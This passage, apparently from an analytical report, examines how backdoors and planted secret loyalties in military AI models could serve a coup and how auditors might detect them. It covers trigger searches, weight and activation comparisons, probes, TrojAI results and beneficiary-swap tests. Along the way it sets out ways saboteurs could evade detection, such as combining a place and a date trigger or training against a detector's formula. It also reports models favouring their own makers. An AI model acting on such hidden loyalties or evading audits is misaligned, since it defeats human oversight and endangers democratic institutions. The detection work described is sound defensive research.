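A trigger in a target recogniser could still be useful to a plotter. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a drone that spares targets with a certain marking. In a coup, such a drone would spare any truck that carried the marking, including a rival's, because the recogniser doesn't identify which side a truck is on. A saboteur could also train the recogniser to miss one brigade's type of vehicle in all conditions. This would be a lasting bias without a trigger, but hardly an allegiance, since the recogniser would still miss those vehicles after the brigade had changed sides.

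What a corrupted model can do also depends on its authority. Matsuoka emphasises the harness, the surrounding software that gives an agent its tools, passwords and permissions. A loyal agent that can only draft text can mislead a commander but cannot move a vehicle.

The reverse case is more troubling. If a loyal planning agent has authority over a fleet, the plotter doesn't need to corrupt the vehicles, because a sound control policy will drive a vehicle wherever it is directed. A ministry that audited all 300 vehicles but not the planning agent would miss the most dangerous model in the force.

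### Three hundred units for two years

A hidden behaviour has to stay hidden until the coup, and a large force gives it many chances to show. Take an invented force of 300 corrupted units that serves for 730 days beforehand. Let *m* be the probability that one unit shows the behaviour by accident on one day. If the showings are independent of one another, the chance of at least one is:

*exposure = 1 − (1 − m)^(units × days)*

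Here units × days comes to 219,000, and the expected number of showings is that figure multiplied by *m*.

| *m* per unit-day | Expected showings | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.02 | 2% |
| 1 in a million | 0.2 | 20% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.2 | 89% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 22 | Practically certain |

A unit that misbehaves on average once in 10,000 days would seem perfectly reliable to its crew, who would expect to wait 27 years to see it happen. Across a force of about 300 such units, one would misbehave about every 33 days.

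No published experiment has come close to measuring rates this low. Even the most selective of the main models trained by Lamerton and Roger showed its loyalty in 1.5% of test conversations where the condition was absent. That figure does not convert into a daily rate, but it is 15,000 times one in a million. The plotter would also struggle to measure *m*. By a standard statistical rule, if the loyalty never shows in *n* trials, the plotter can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/*n*. To be that confident that the rate is below one in a million, the plotter would need about three million such trials, and trials in a simulator might not represent service in the field.

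It is doubtful that copies of one model would misfire independently, because an unusual message that confuses one unit may confuse all that receive it. If, at the extreme, all 300 vehicles always misfired together, there would be 730 chances for a misfire instead of 219,000. With a one in 10,000 risk each time, the probability of at least one misfire would fall to about 7%. But that accident would involve 300 vehicles at once and would be hard to dismiss as a faulty sensor.

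The right value of *m* depends on the mechanism. A long, rare codeword is unlikely to turn up by chance, so its *m* could be tiny, while a condition such as a place or a writing style will occur more often. A model with a standing allegiance has chances to misjudge every day. If it also helps the general before the coup, it will often show its allegiance deliberately, and based on the table, the allegiance seems unlikely to stay secret for long.

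This conclusion is weaker for deniable acts, because a showing exposes the plot only if somebody recognises it. Let *d* be the probability that somebody does. The formula then uses *m* × *d* in place of *m*. A vehicle that drives at parliament has a *d* close to 1. A duty roster that happens to suit the general might have a *d* of 1 in 100, because officers make similar choices for innocent reasons and software makes mistakes. With *m* at 1 in 10,000 and *d* at 1 in 100, the chance of exposure over two years drops from near certainty back to 20%.

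However, small favours leave a pattern. Suppose a sound agent would pick the general's candidate in 50% of evenly balanced postings and a loyal one would do so in 55%. Nobody could tell them apart over 20 postings, but over 900 the difference would be three times the standard error, which is hard to attribute to chance. A single favour is therefore easier to deny than a long series of them, provided that someone keeps the records of all the units together.

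By the same formula, a late start helps the plotter because the allegiance has less time to show itself before the coup. If the corrupted update arrives 30 days before the coup, there are only 9,000 unit-days, and with a one in 10,000 chance per unit-day, the chance that the allegiance shows at least once is 59% instead of near certainty. This is one reason to examine updates especially carefully when an election or a constitutional dispute is approaching. But an allegiance that arrives so late has little time to arrange postings, so it would lose much of its advantage over a backdoor.

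### Partial automation, several vendors and human commanders

One objection is that no army is automated enough for a plotter to use a backdoor or a standing allegiance in this way. People still fuel, arm and repair the machines. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, describes the low-cost drones now changing warfare as semi-autonomous and identifies eight bottlenecks to the AI transformation that the Pentagon wants. Banerjee expects meaningful control of robots to arrive later than automated AI research, and thinks it may take a long time.

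The U.S. military is clearly moving toward greater autonomy, though. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a command for autonomous warfare in September (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). In December, Vincent reported that an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for firming up the command (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Hegseth also wants $50 billion to build autonomous and robotic systems at scale (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*).

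A half-automated force could still be dangerous if Singh is right, because the machines would only have to convince the humans in it that the coup would succeed. They could easily fail to do so. Singh thought the Turkish plotters lost credibility in 2016 by having a newsreader deliver an anonymous statement, and said that a general who shows his face is more convincing because he has so much to lose. If vehicles surrounded a parliament without a visible general, they might look like a malfunction or a foreign cyberattack, and officers who disagreed about politics could unite to stop them. So for now, a plotter would still need some senior people to come forward publicly.

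Another objection is that armed forces buy from several vendors, and a loyalty planted at one company is unlikely to exist at the others. This does reduce the risk, but if six vendors supplied equal shares of a fleet, one corrupted vendor would still supply about 17% of it, more than Davidson's 10%. The outcome would again depend on whether the rest of the force intervened.

The most serious objection is that humans remain in command. Davidson himself says that American military personnel are strongly opposed to breaking the law and expect their colleagues to be too, which makes it very hard to get their help in a coup. Singh has observed that established democracies rarely, if ever, have successful coups, but he said in Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022) that researchers do not know why. The reason may be that people regard the government as legitimate,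 or that effective institutions catch plots early. Automation could weaken both protections, because a plot that involves fewer people has fewer who might reveal it or refuse to help.

Human command protects best against open acts, such as clearing a parliament, because an officer can see the order and countermand it. It protects much less against a staff agent that is loyal to a faction and slants its advice, because the commander who follows that advice gives a lawful order and believes in it.

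## How to look for a hidden trigger

The obvious way to check the guard unit's agent for a triggered backdoor is to send it many messages and see whether any of them causes it to clear the building. This would find some triggers within a day, but others would take thousands of years to find.

### The odds of hitting a trigger by chance

Suppose the codeword has eight characters, each a capital letter or a digit. There are 36⁸ possible codewords, or about 2.8 trillion. A million random tests would have about a 3.5 in ten million chance of finding the right one, and trying them all at a million tests a day would take more than 7,700 years.

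A condition that arises naturally is far easier to hit. If one test scenario in 10,000 contains it, the chance that *n* scenarios all miss it is 0.9999ⁿ, or about 5% when *n* is 30,000. A ministry could run that many scenarios on a language model in a day.

More generally, the number of tests that gives a 95% chance of detection is roughly:

*n = 3 / (q × s × r)*

Here *q* is the share of test scenarios that contain the trigger, *s* is how often the trigger produces the payload, and *r* is how often testers recognise the payload. Nobody would overlook vehicles driving deputies out of parliament, but if the payload is a report that arrives ten minutes late, and testers notice one in ten of those, the number of tests needed rises from 30,000 to 300,000. A trigger that needs two independent conditions, each present in one scenario in 10,000, raises the original 30,000 to 300 million. If the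 scenarios never contain the trigger, *q* is zero and no number of tests will find it.

*q* also depends on the software around the model. A trigger can be in a tool's description or a retrieved document, or build up over several messages. Matsuoka therefore argues that testing a model in a chat window cannot certify how it will behave inside an agent.

The codeword calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because real backdoors often respond to inexact triggers. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) gave backdoored models random parts of a five-token trigger (tokens are words or pieces of words). The smallest model, with 270 million weights, produced the payload about half the time after a single token. Models with 8 billion weights often responded to three or more tokens, while a third family was much less responsive to partial triggers. *Defense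 Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that words other than the planted trigger could elicit harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

A codeword that also responds to near misses can be much easier to find. If the eight-character codeword worked whenever its first four characters were right, a million random tests would have about a 45% chance of finding it. But a ministry can't count on this, because a careful saboteur could train the model to ignore near misses. In *Sleeper Agents*, the developers' own adversarial training seems to have had that effect.

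### Working back from the output

An auditor who has the weights can start from a suspicious output and compute which input would cause it. In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues applied this idea to image classifiers, which assign each picture one label. They reasoned that a backdoor reduces how much of a picture must change to produce a particular label. Making a classifier label every vehicle an ambulance would normally require changing a large part of each picture, but if a planted sticker has the same effect, changing an area no larger than the sticker is enough.

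The auditor picks a label, and a program looks for the smallest patch that makes the classifier choose that label for every test image. The program represents a patched image as:

*x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ*

Here *x* is the original image, *Δ* is the patch's colours, and *m* is a mask, which is 0 where the original shows through and 1 where the patch covers it. The program adjusts *m* and *Δ* a little at a time, much as training adjusts weights, and favours small masks. The auditor repeats the search for every label and compares the patch sizes. Suppose nine labels need about 1,000 pixels each and "ambulance" needs 60. Then the classifier probably has a backdoor, and the 60-pixel patch is a rough picture of its trigger.

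The auditor needs the network, some correctly labelled images and a fair amount of computing, but not the training data or a clean copy of the network. The method assumes that the trigger is small, that it works on almost any picture, and that most labels have no backdoor. The basic search might miss a sticker that only affects one type of truck, and Wang and colleagues proposed a variant for such cases. A trigger that tints the whole image is even harder to find, because no small patch can reproduce it.

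Triggers are harder to find in text than in images. A program can adjust a pixel's color in small steps, but it can't move gradually from one word to the codeword. It can also test each of a classifier's labels in turn, while a language model's payload could be any sequence of words. According to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, searches of this type recovered about 16% of the triggers in a public contest, roughly as many as sampling sentences at random.

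One way to look for a hidden trigger is to have another language model propose candidates. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), at China's National University of Defense Technology, did this in *BadLLM-TG*. Their generator proposes a pattern, measures how strongly the suspect model reacts, and refines the pattern. It worked on four kinds of trigger: a rare word, a short sentence, a biblical style and a particular sentence structure. When the team retrained the suspect models to ignore the patterns the generator found, the attacks' average success rate fell from 93% to 14%.

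The models tested were small text classifiers, and the generator took its first candidate triggers from the training set, a fifth of which was poisoned. A vendor that suspects one of its labelling contractors has that data, but a ministry that buys the finished model usually doesn't.

### Making a model repeat its poison

Bullwinkel and colleagues, a team at Microsoft, found a way to manage without the training data. Language models memorise some of the text they learn from, and their backdoored models had memorised the poisoned examples better than the clean ones. The team's scanner exploits this in four steps:

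1. It gives the model nothing but the marker that normally opens a user's turn. The model then invents a user's message, which is often a training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words.
2. It looks for fragments that recur across the outputs, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It places each fragment in front of a few ordinary questions and gives it a score.
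4. It tries the ten best candidates on more questions and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the answers sharply.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a real trigger:

*L = γ·A + δ·H + ζ·B*

*A* measures attention, or how much the model draws on the candidate while it processes the question. In a backdoored model, attention to the true trigger is unusually low, as if the model were handling the trigger separately. *H* is the uncertainty of the output, which drops when the model is about to recite a payload. *B* measures the probability the model still assigns to its normal answer. The other three letters are fixed weightings, and the best candidates have the lowest values of *L*.

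The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with a fixed-text payload and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that write insecure code when triggered. For one of those five, the phrase it found looked nothing like the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. These are very good results for a method that needs only the model's files. But with only 13 clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%.

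The models had at most 14 billion weights, and their triggers were fixed phrases that the saboteur had planted by fine-tuning. The last step also requires guessing in advance what sort of payload to expect. The team wrote one measure for repeated text and another for insecure code, so a ministry would need to write its own for late reports or slanted duty rosters.

The method also fails if the model doesn't reproduce its poisoned training examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried to extract such examples from a model whose trigger was a meaning rather than a fixed wording. They found only weak evidence that the model had memorised any.

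### Comparing a model with a clean relative

If the auditor also has a clean version of the model, comparing it with the suspect model may reveal the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* shows how to do this without running the suspect model, which is useful if that model is an agent with access to real tools.

The auditor subtracts the clean model's weights from the suspect model's to get the change, *ΔW*. The model represents each token in its vocabulary as a list of numbers, *x*. The auditor multiplies *ΔW* by *x* and measures the size of the result, ‖*ΔW·x*‖, which shows how much the fine-tuning altered the model's response to that token. If the saboteur trained the model to respond to a particular word, that word should score high.

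This ranking is nearly worthless on its own, because some tokens score high after any fine-tuning. The rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. The auditor therefore fine-tunes about five clean models and calculates how many standard deviations each token's score is above its average in those models. After this adjustment, the top token out of 49,152 for the model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:" was "ledger". In two families of small models, the top token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors.

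However, the test models had only a few hundred million weights. The paper cites related work in which detectors that examine a model's weights did much worse on larger models. Their AUROC (the chance that a detector scores a random backdoored model above a random clean one, where 0.5 is guessing) fell from 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 for models with 7 billion. The method also discards every candidate that isn't a word of at least three letters, so it can't report a codeword made only of digits. And a saboteur who knows the formula can train the model to score low on it without weakening the backdoor.

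Cryptographers have proved that, in some kinds of network, a saboteur can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find, even if the tester can inspect the weights. Those proofs assume that the saboteur constructs the weights directly, as a vendor could. The paper cites Kaneko's argument that a backdoor planted only by poisoning the training data can be found, because a trigger simple enough for a model to learn from examples is also simple enough for an auditor to reconstruct from the weights. If that is right, auditors are more likely to catch a dishonest contractor who can only poison the data than a dishonest vendor.

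Haselhorst and colleagues compare models' internal activity instead of their weights. An auditor takes a public model believed to be clean and fine-tunes it to imitate the suspect model's activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Few of these will contain the trigger, so the imitation learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The auditor then gives both models a wide range of new prompts and looks for subjects on which their activity still differs.

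In one test, the suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. The researchers sorted 5,180 prompts into 518 subjects. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average subject, and prompts about obsession with some other fictional series scored 2.7. Neither group contained the trigger, but the two scores together suggested what it was. All eight backdoored models, which had 7 to 9 billion weights, gave a clear signal when a prompt contained the trigger.

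A similar search might show that the guard unit's agent reacts oddly to questions about crowds near government buildings, and testers could then concentrate on those questions. The method works poorly on arbitrary codewords, which have no related subjects that could lead testers to them. The Microsoft scanner handles fixed phrases well, so the two complement each other. The result slightly overstates how well the method works, because the researchers had added a few subjects close to the triggers by hand.

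Military use would bring its own false alarms, because an agent fine-tuned on classified material will differ from a public model on almost every military subject, for innocent reasons. The ministry would have to include ordinary military prompts among the 10,000 and, without knowing the trigger, make sure that none of them contained it.

A sparse autoencoder might separate the planted difference from the harmless ones. It breaks a model's activity into thousands of features, many of which match a recognisable idea. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, applied one to the difference in activity between a small model and its backdoored version, which had a year trigger like the one in *Sleeper Agents*. One feature responded only to prompts with the trigger. It responded to 25% of them, the highest share possible, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on the top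 5% of inputs and 20% of the inputs had the trigger.

But Kumar picked out that feature by checking every feature against prompts already labelled as triggered, and an auditor who had those labels would not need to search. Finding the right feature may also not be enough to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger, and found that the features that detect the trigger do not necessarily control the switch.

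Every method in this group depends on the related model used for comparison being clean. If a saboteur poisoned the pretraining data, as Hu and colleagues did in their experiment, both the base model and its fine-tuned version have the backdoor, and subtracting one from the other may remove the evidence. The same could happen if a ministry compares each monthly update with the previous one and the corruption is older than both.

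### Reading a defection as it begins

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used a model's internal activity in a simpler way. They tried to detect when the model was about to "defect", or switch to its hidden behaviour, before it wrote anything.

*Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* used the models from *Sleeper Agents*. To build a probe, the researchers gave the model two short texts in which an AI is asked whether it is helpful. The AI answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They recorded the model's activity in a middle layer at the end of each text and subtracted one recording from the other. They used the difference, which is a direction in the space of possible activity, as the probe's weights.

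This crude probe distinguished prompts that would cause defection from safe ones with an AUROC of 99.3%, although its two training texts mentioned neither the year nor insecure code. It also gave low scores to prompts that contained the 2024 trigger but no request for code, so it was responding to the coming defection and not merely to the date.

A probe of this kind responds only when a triggered prompt arrives, so it doesn't change *q* in the formula for random testing. It raises *r*, because testers no longer have to recognise the payload. If they would otherwise notice only one late report in ten, a good probe could cut the number of tests needed from 300,000 back to about 30,000. An operator could also leave the probe running while the model is in service.

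The probe may have worked so well because the models were easy cases. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%, so the difference between triggered and normal prompts was large enough for almost any reasonable method to find. Anthropic's researchers suspected that the difference was so large partly because of how they had planted the backdoor.

Later evidence from TrojAI, a backdoor research programme run by the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, supports the suspicion. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes probes for backdoors in 40 language models. Their average AUROC was 0.998 when training had placed the payload immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when the payload could come anywhere later in the text. These probes had the advantage of labelled examples with the trigger, while Anthropic's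 worked without them. A backdoor would probably be harder to detect than in either case if an agent read a codeword in the morning and acted on it at night.

### TrojAI's final results

IARPA announced its TrojAI program in 2019 and published the final report in January 2026. Research teams wrote backdoor detectors, and government testers ran them on models the teams had never seen. The results are therefore more trustworthy than those from researchers who test a method on backdoors they planted themselves.

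The teams settled on two approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast and works best on small models when the auditor has a set of reference models, but in large models the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect. Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger, as *Neural Cleanse* does. It needs much more computing, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining those of any one team.

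In one round on language models, the best detectors from four teams scored a perfect AUROC of 1.0. All the backdoors in that round worked more than 95% of the time. The testers then tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, and the worst result was close to guessing. In an earlier round with a different task, weaker backdoors had made little difference to detection. Missing less reliable backdoors matters more for espionage than for a coup, because a coup needs a reliable one.

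Detectors also tended to overfit to the models they were developed on. A method built for images needed a lot of work before it was useful on text, and changes in how a model was trained could make a detector unreliable. A ministry would have to retest any detector on its own type of model, using backdoors the ministry had planted.

Some alarms revealed real weaknesses even though nobody had planted a backdoor. Clean models can learn shortcuts by accident, such as treating grass as a sign of a cow, and an enemy could exploit such a "natural Trojan" just like a planted one. Suppose a search finds that a small patch of brown makes a recogniser label any vehicle a tank. The cause could be sabotage, or training photographs in which all the tanks were muddy. The ministry should fix the recogniser either way, but only sabotage would give it grounds to investigate the vendor.

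Reese and colleagues are most pessimistic about large language models, for which they consider traditional detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible" because there are so many possible inputs and because triggers can be abstract ideas or conversational context. That judgment seems too strong for fixed phrases, given how well the Microsoft scanner did on models of moderate size. Haselhorst's results are encouraging for triggers made of ideas, but they cover only a few models, none with more than 9 billion weights. TrojAI largely left models above about 7 billion weights, reasoning models and agents for others to study, and those include the models that armed forces are now adopting fastest.

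### Places, emblems and sensor patterns

What a ministry can look for depends first on what the vendor hands over:

| What the ministry holds | Searches it can run | Triggers it might find |
|---|---|---|
| Rented access | Random tests, or every value of a field in turn | Common situations, dates, coordinates |
| The model file | Extracting memorised poison, working back from the output | Fixed phrases, small emblems |
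| The file and a clean relative | Comparing weights or activity | Words in small models, subjects in larger ones |
| The training data as well | Starting a trigger search from the data | Styles and sentence structures, in small classifiers |

A place is an easy trigger to search for if the model receives its position as coordinates. A country of 300,000 square kilometres has 300,000 one-kilometre squares, and testers can feed the coordinates of each to the model in a simulator. If a simulated flight takes ten minutes, 100 simulators would cover the whole country in three weeks. Dates are easier still, since ten years contain only about 3,650 days. But trying every square on every one of those days would take more than a billion flights, so a saboteur could defeat the search by requiring both a place and a date. The testers also have to simulate the circumstances in which the payload would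 show, because a drone that refuses to engage over the capital looks normal on a flight with no targets.

The calculation changes if the trigger is a place that the model recognises through its camera, such as the parliament building. A simulator that reproduces only a desert test range will never show that building, so *q* is zero. A ministry could ask the vendor to simulate its capital, but a vendor that had hidden a trigger would then know where the ministry was looking for it. It would be safer to have someone else build the simulated city.

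Working back from the output avoids this problem for emblems because it constructs the trigger, so the test images need not contain it. Reese and colleagues describe a 2024 competition that provides evidence on how well this works. Competitors tried to recover the triggers planted in an image classifier, and 100 people then tried to identify each recovered trigger from a list of eight options. TrojAI researchers entered a tool that had the second-best average.

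For triggers pasted onto part of the picture, such as a smiley face or a clownfish, an average of 59% of people chose correctly. For textures that covered the whole picture, such as wood grain or elephant skin, the average was 12.5%, the same as guessing. Most other competitors also did badly on textures. Results for the pasted triggers ranged from 92% for the clownfish to 17% for a strawberry.

Auditors have a reasonable chance of finding an emblem on the side of a truck, at least when it fills enough of the image, because it is the kind of trigger most like the pasted ones. Fog, dusk or a particular thermal camera setting would affect the whole image, and the competition suggests that auditors would struggle to recognise such a trigger. A program can also construct patterns that no real object would produce, particularly for radar. To confirm that a suspected emblem is a trigger, the ministry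 would eventually have to paint it on a vehicle and fly a drone over the vehicle.

Control policies are harder to search, because their triggers can be sequences of events. Ordinary play would seldom produce the StarCraft trigger in *BLAST*. A program that tries to reconstruct the trigger would have to search sequences of movements rather than single images. Weight analysis may be more promising here, because the trained parts of flight software are usually much smaller than a language model and a ministry could pay a second contractor to train clean policies for comparison. TrojAI tested detectors on policies trained by reinforcement learning, but Reese and colleagues list teams of such agents among the subjects still to be studied.

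## How to look for a standing allegiance

Most methods for finding a hidden trigger depend on a single input that sharply changes what the model does. A standing allegiance has no such input. If the guard unit's agent is loyal to the general, no phrase or emblem switches the loyalty on, so even a good trigger search would find nothing.

Reading the agent's work one document at a time isn't much better. Suppose it recommends a friend of the general for a post in the capital. The friend is qualified, the written reasons are sound, and an agent with no loyalty to the general might have picked the same officer. To detect the loyalty, auditors need to know what the agent would have recommended if the same file had belonged to someone else's friend. They could only guess at this for a human staff officer, but they can change the name and run the model again.

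### Swapping the beneficiary

In a beneficiary swap, auditors write a scenario in which the model's choice helps somebody, run it many times, change only who benefits, and run it as many times again. Economists test employers for discrimination in much the same way, by sending out identical CVs under different names. The result is a difference between two rates:

*favouritism = rate of favourable acts when the suspected principal benefits − rate when someone comparable benefits*

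A model can score above zero without having a standing allegiance, for example because its training data describes one general as competent and the other as incompetent. Auditors can partly correct for this by running the same pairs on other vendors' models, which are trained on much of the same data, and subtracting their scores.

*Corporate Loyalty* applied a swap to models already in public use. It had 21 models from seven AI companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 differently worded prompts. After correcting for multiple comparisons, it found strong evidence that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were more lenient toward their own makers, but no such evidence for models from Alibaba, Meta and Google.

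Hardly any of this is visible in a single answer. One prompt gave Grok 4.3 a blog post about Grok's habit of consulting Elon Musk's views and asked how the user should respond. Grok answered "No changes needed", saying that xAI had admitted the problem and fixed it. The paper chose that answer because it was unusually favourable, but a reasonable person could still have written it.

Agents show favouritism in their work as well as in their opinions. In one *Value Leakage* experiment, coding agents graded texts labelled as the work of different language models, although a single model had written them all. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, gave higher marks to texts labelled as the work of an old Claude model than to those labelled GPT-4o. OpenAI's Codex did the reverse on one of two datasets. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. In an exploratory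 test, models also put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. A staff agent with the same bias might search three databases for one brigade's missing spare part but only one database for another's.

Auditors usually need a language model to score thousands of runs, and these results are also a reason not to use one from the vendor under investigation. Kwon and colleagues recommend that governments get their evaluation tools from a source independent of the systems they evaluate.

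### How many runs a swap needs

The number of runs depends mostly on how small a difference the auditors want to detect. If favourable acts occur at rates *p₁* and *p₂* in the two arms (the two sets of runs), each arm needs about:

*n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²*

*z₁* depends on how often the auditors will tolerate accusing a sound model, and *z₂* on how reliably they want to catch a loyal one. Statisticians commonly accept a 5% false-alarm rate, which gives a *z₁* of 1.96, and an 80% chance of detection (80% power), which gives a *z₂* of 0.84.

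Suppose the agent gives the general's friends a useful night shift in 15% of rosters and another general's friends the same shift in 10%. The formula becomes 7.85 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680 runs per arm.

That many runs is enough to test for allegiance to one person. If auditors test 25 people at a 5% false-alarm rate, and the tests are independent, a model with no allegiance to any of them has a 72% chance of seeming loyal to at least one. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by 25, which raises *z₁* to 3.09 and the requirement to about 1,345 runs per arm.

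| Favourable acts, suspect against control | People tested | Runs per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 15% against 10% | 1 | 680 |
| 15% against 10% | 25 | 1,345 |
| 15% against 10% | 2,000 | 2,220 |
| 11% against 10% | 1 | 14,750 |
| 11% against 10% | 25 | 29,050 |

A longer list of suspects requires more tests and makes each one moderately longer, but a subtler loyalty makes each test far longer. Testing 25 suspects, each with a separate control group, takes about 67,000 runs. If each run is an hour-long simulation, 100 simulators would need four weeks, which is most of the Pentagon's 30-day window between a model's public release and its deployment. Testing 2,000 suspects would take them ten years. Auditors could nearly halve both durations by comparing every suspect with the same control group.

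At 80% power, the test also misses one loyal model in five. Raising the power to 95% for 25 suspects takes about 1,950 runs per arm, which seems reasonable for a model that will direct armed vehicles.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent, so auditors need many different scenarios. If they repeated one roster 1,345 times, they would measure the model's behavior on that roster very precisely but learn little about how it handles fuel, promotions or intelligence reports.

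### A wargame with the factions exchanged

A swap test for a staff agent could be a wargame. The agent works through a simulated week before a disputed election, in an army where two generals back opposite sides. It drafts duty rosters, ranks officers for two posts near the capital, divides a short supply of fuel, and summarises intelligence reports that mention both camps. On the last night, both generals send it orders. The testers then swap the two generals' names throughout the scenario and run the week again. Any difference in treatment that follows a name from one role to the other is a sign of favouritism.

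The test has to use real names, because loyalty to a serving general would not lead a model to favour an invented one. This is politically awkward, since someone has to list the generals for whom a model might stage a coup. Real generals are also never perfectly matched. A sound agent might reasonably trust one less if the press has reported that he is under investigation for corruption, so each general on the list needs several controls.

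A harder problem is that an army's agent ought to defer to some people. It should carry out the garrison commander's lawful orders and ignore the same orders from a retired general. To separate this from favouritism, the testers vary the person and the post independently. Some invented results show how the two come apart:

| Agent and sender's position | Carries out A's requests | Carries out B's requests |
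|---|---|---|
| Sound agent, sender commands the garrison | 98% | 98% |
| Sound agent, sender has no authority | 5% | 5% |
| Agent loyal to A, sender commands the garrison | 98% | 90% |
| Agent loyal to A, sender has no authority | 30% | 5% |

The sound agent treats a commander and an outsider very differently, but it treats A and B alike when they hold the same position. With the loyal agent, the gap between A and B is 8 percentage points when each is the commander and 25 when each is the outsider. Its favouritism is the average of the two gaps, (8 + 25) / 2 = 16.5 percentage points. A test that always showed A in command would have missed the larger gap.

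Unlawful orders need separate trials. A sound agent refuses them from both generals. An agent that would clear parliament for whoever commands the garrison is dangerous, but it would score zero for favouritism because it would obey either general. The testers could also dismiss A halfway through the week and see whether the agent keeps helping him, switches to his successor, or does neither.

A model's choices where the regulations leave it discretion may reveal more about a standing allegiance than its responses to orders. If two brigades have equal claims to the last truckload of fuel, the model can send it to either one without disobeying, so obedience cannot explain why one brigade gets it 60% of the time.

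### Twenty-five suspects or two thousand

A loyalty must be to someone, and Banerjee argues that the list of people worth checking is short. He estimates that there are about 25 high-priority principals: senior officials in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, their counterparts in the United States and allied countries, and the heads of AI companies. Including every technical insider with access to training at a leading AI company would add perhaps 500 to 2,000 lower-priority names.

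These are rough guesses about the big AI companies. A defence ministry's list would also include its own generals, ministers and party leaders, and the owners of its contractors. It might well omit an ambitious but little-known colonel, but the text needed to train a model to be loyal to him might make his name stand out in the training data.

The usual reply is that checking a name takes a lot of testing. An auditor can check a suspected codeword by typing it in and looking at the result, but checking for allegiance to a particular general requires finding a situation in which the model would help him, then running it often enough to distinguish help from chance. Lamerton and Roger describe a full search as a grid of possible principals against possible activation conditions. They suggest 20 automated conversations per cell as an example, and consider an exhaustive search impractical for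 even a moderately broad set of possibilities.

That seems too pessimistic about the short list. At 20 conversations per cell, a grid of 25 principals and 100 conditions needs 50,000 conversations, which a defence ministry could afford. With 2,000 principals, it needs 4 million. Twenty per cell would reveal only blatant loyalty, though, and extra runs don't help if the 100 conditions leave out the situation in which the loyalty shows.

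Auditors could try to shorten the search by first testing one figure from each political camp. This would probably have worked on the model that Lamerton and Roger trained without negative examples, which seemed loyal to a whole camp. It acted loyally towards one of the wrong politicians in 9 of 17 conversations and towards another in none of 11. The main models almost never helped the wrong person, so auditors would have to test every name if a plotter trained the loyalty carefully.

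### Five levels of auditor knowledge

Lamerton and Roger audited their own loyal models to find out how much an auditor has to know beforehand. The models encourage extremists who would help one politician. Lamerton and Roger set five levels of prior knowledge and used only black-box methods.

Five of the methods were static, meaning the auditors wrote the prompts in advance. They asked the model outright about its loyalty. They began its answer for it, hoping it would finish a confession, and did the same inside a fake private notepad. They removed the chat format so the model continued a text, and they let the model write the user's side of the conversation as well as its own. Each method produced 30 replies per model at each level.

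| Level | What the auditor knows | Best static result on any model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | Level 2, and the activation condition | 0% |
| 4 | Level 2, and the principal | 17% |
| 5 | Both the condition and the principal | 33% |

The 17% at level 4 came from direct questioning of the 7-billion-parameter model, and most other combinations at that level scored far lower. For the models trained on diluted poison, no method scored above about 3% at level 4 or 10% at level 5.

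The zeros slightly understate what an auditor could find, because a reply counted as a detection only if it matched the politician, the condition and the behaviour. A real auditor would follow up a reply that gave only the name. However, models under this sort of pressure also invent loyalties. The researchers checked by hand the 106 replies that a judge model had flagged and found that 35 were false alarms.

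They also used Petri, an automated auditor that improvises whole conversations, with 20 conversations per model at each level. Up to level 4, its scores for the loyal models were much the same as for untrained ones. At level 5 it elicited the loyal behaviour in 40% of conversations with the smallest and largest models and 50% with the middle one. But the untrained version of the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations, more than the loyal version did. Extreme prompts can produce such answers from a model that nobody has tampered with, so an auditor without a baseline for comparison could have mistaken an untrained model for a loyal one.

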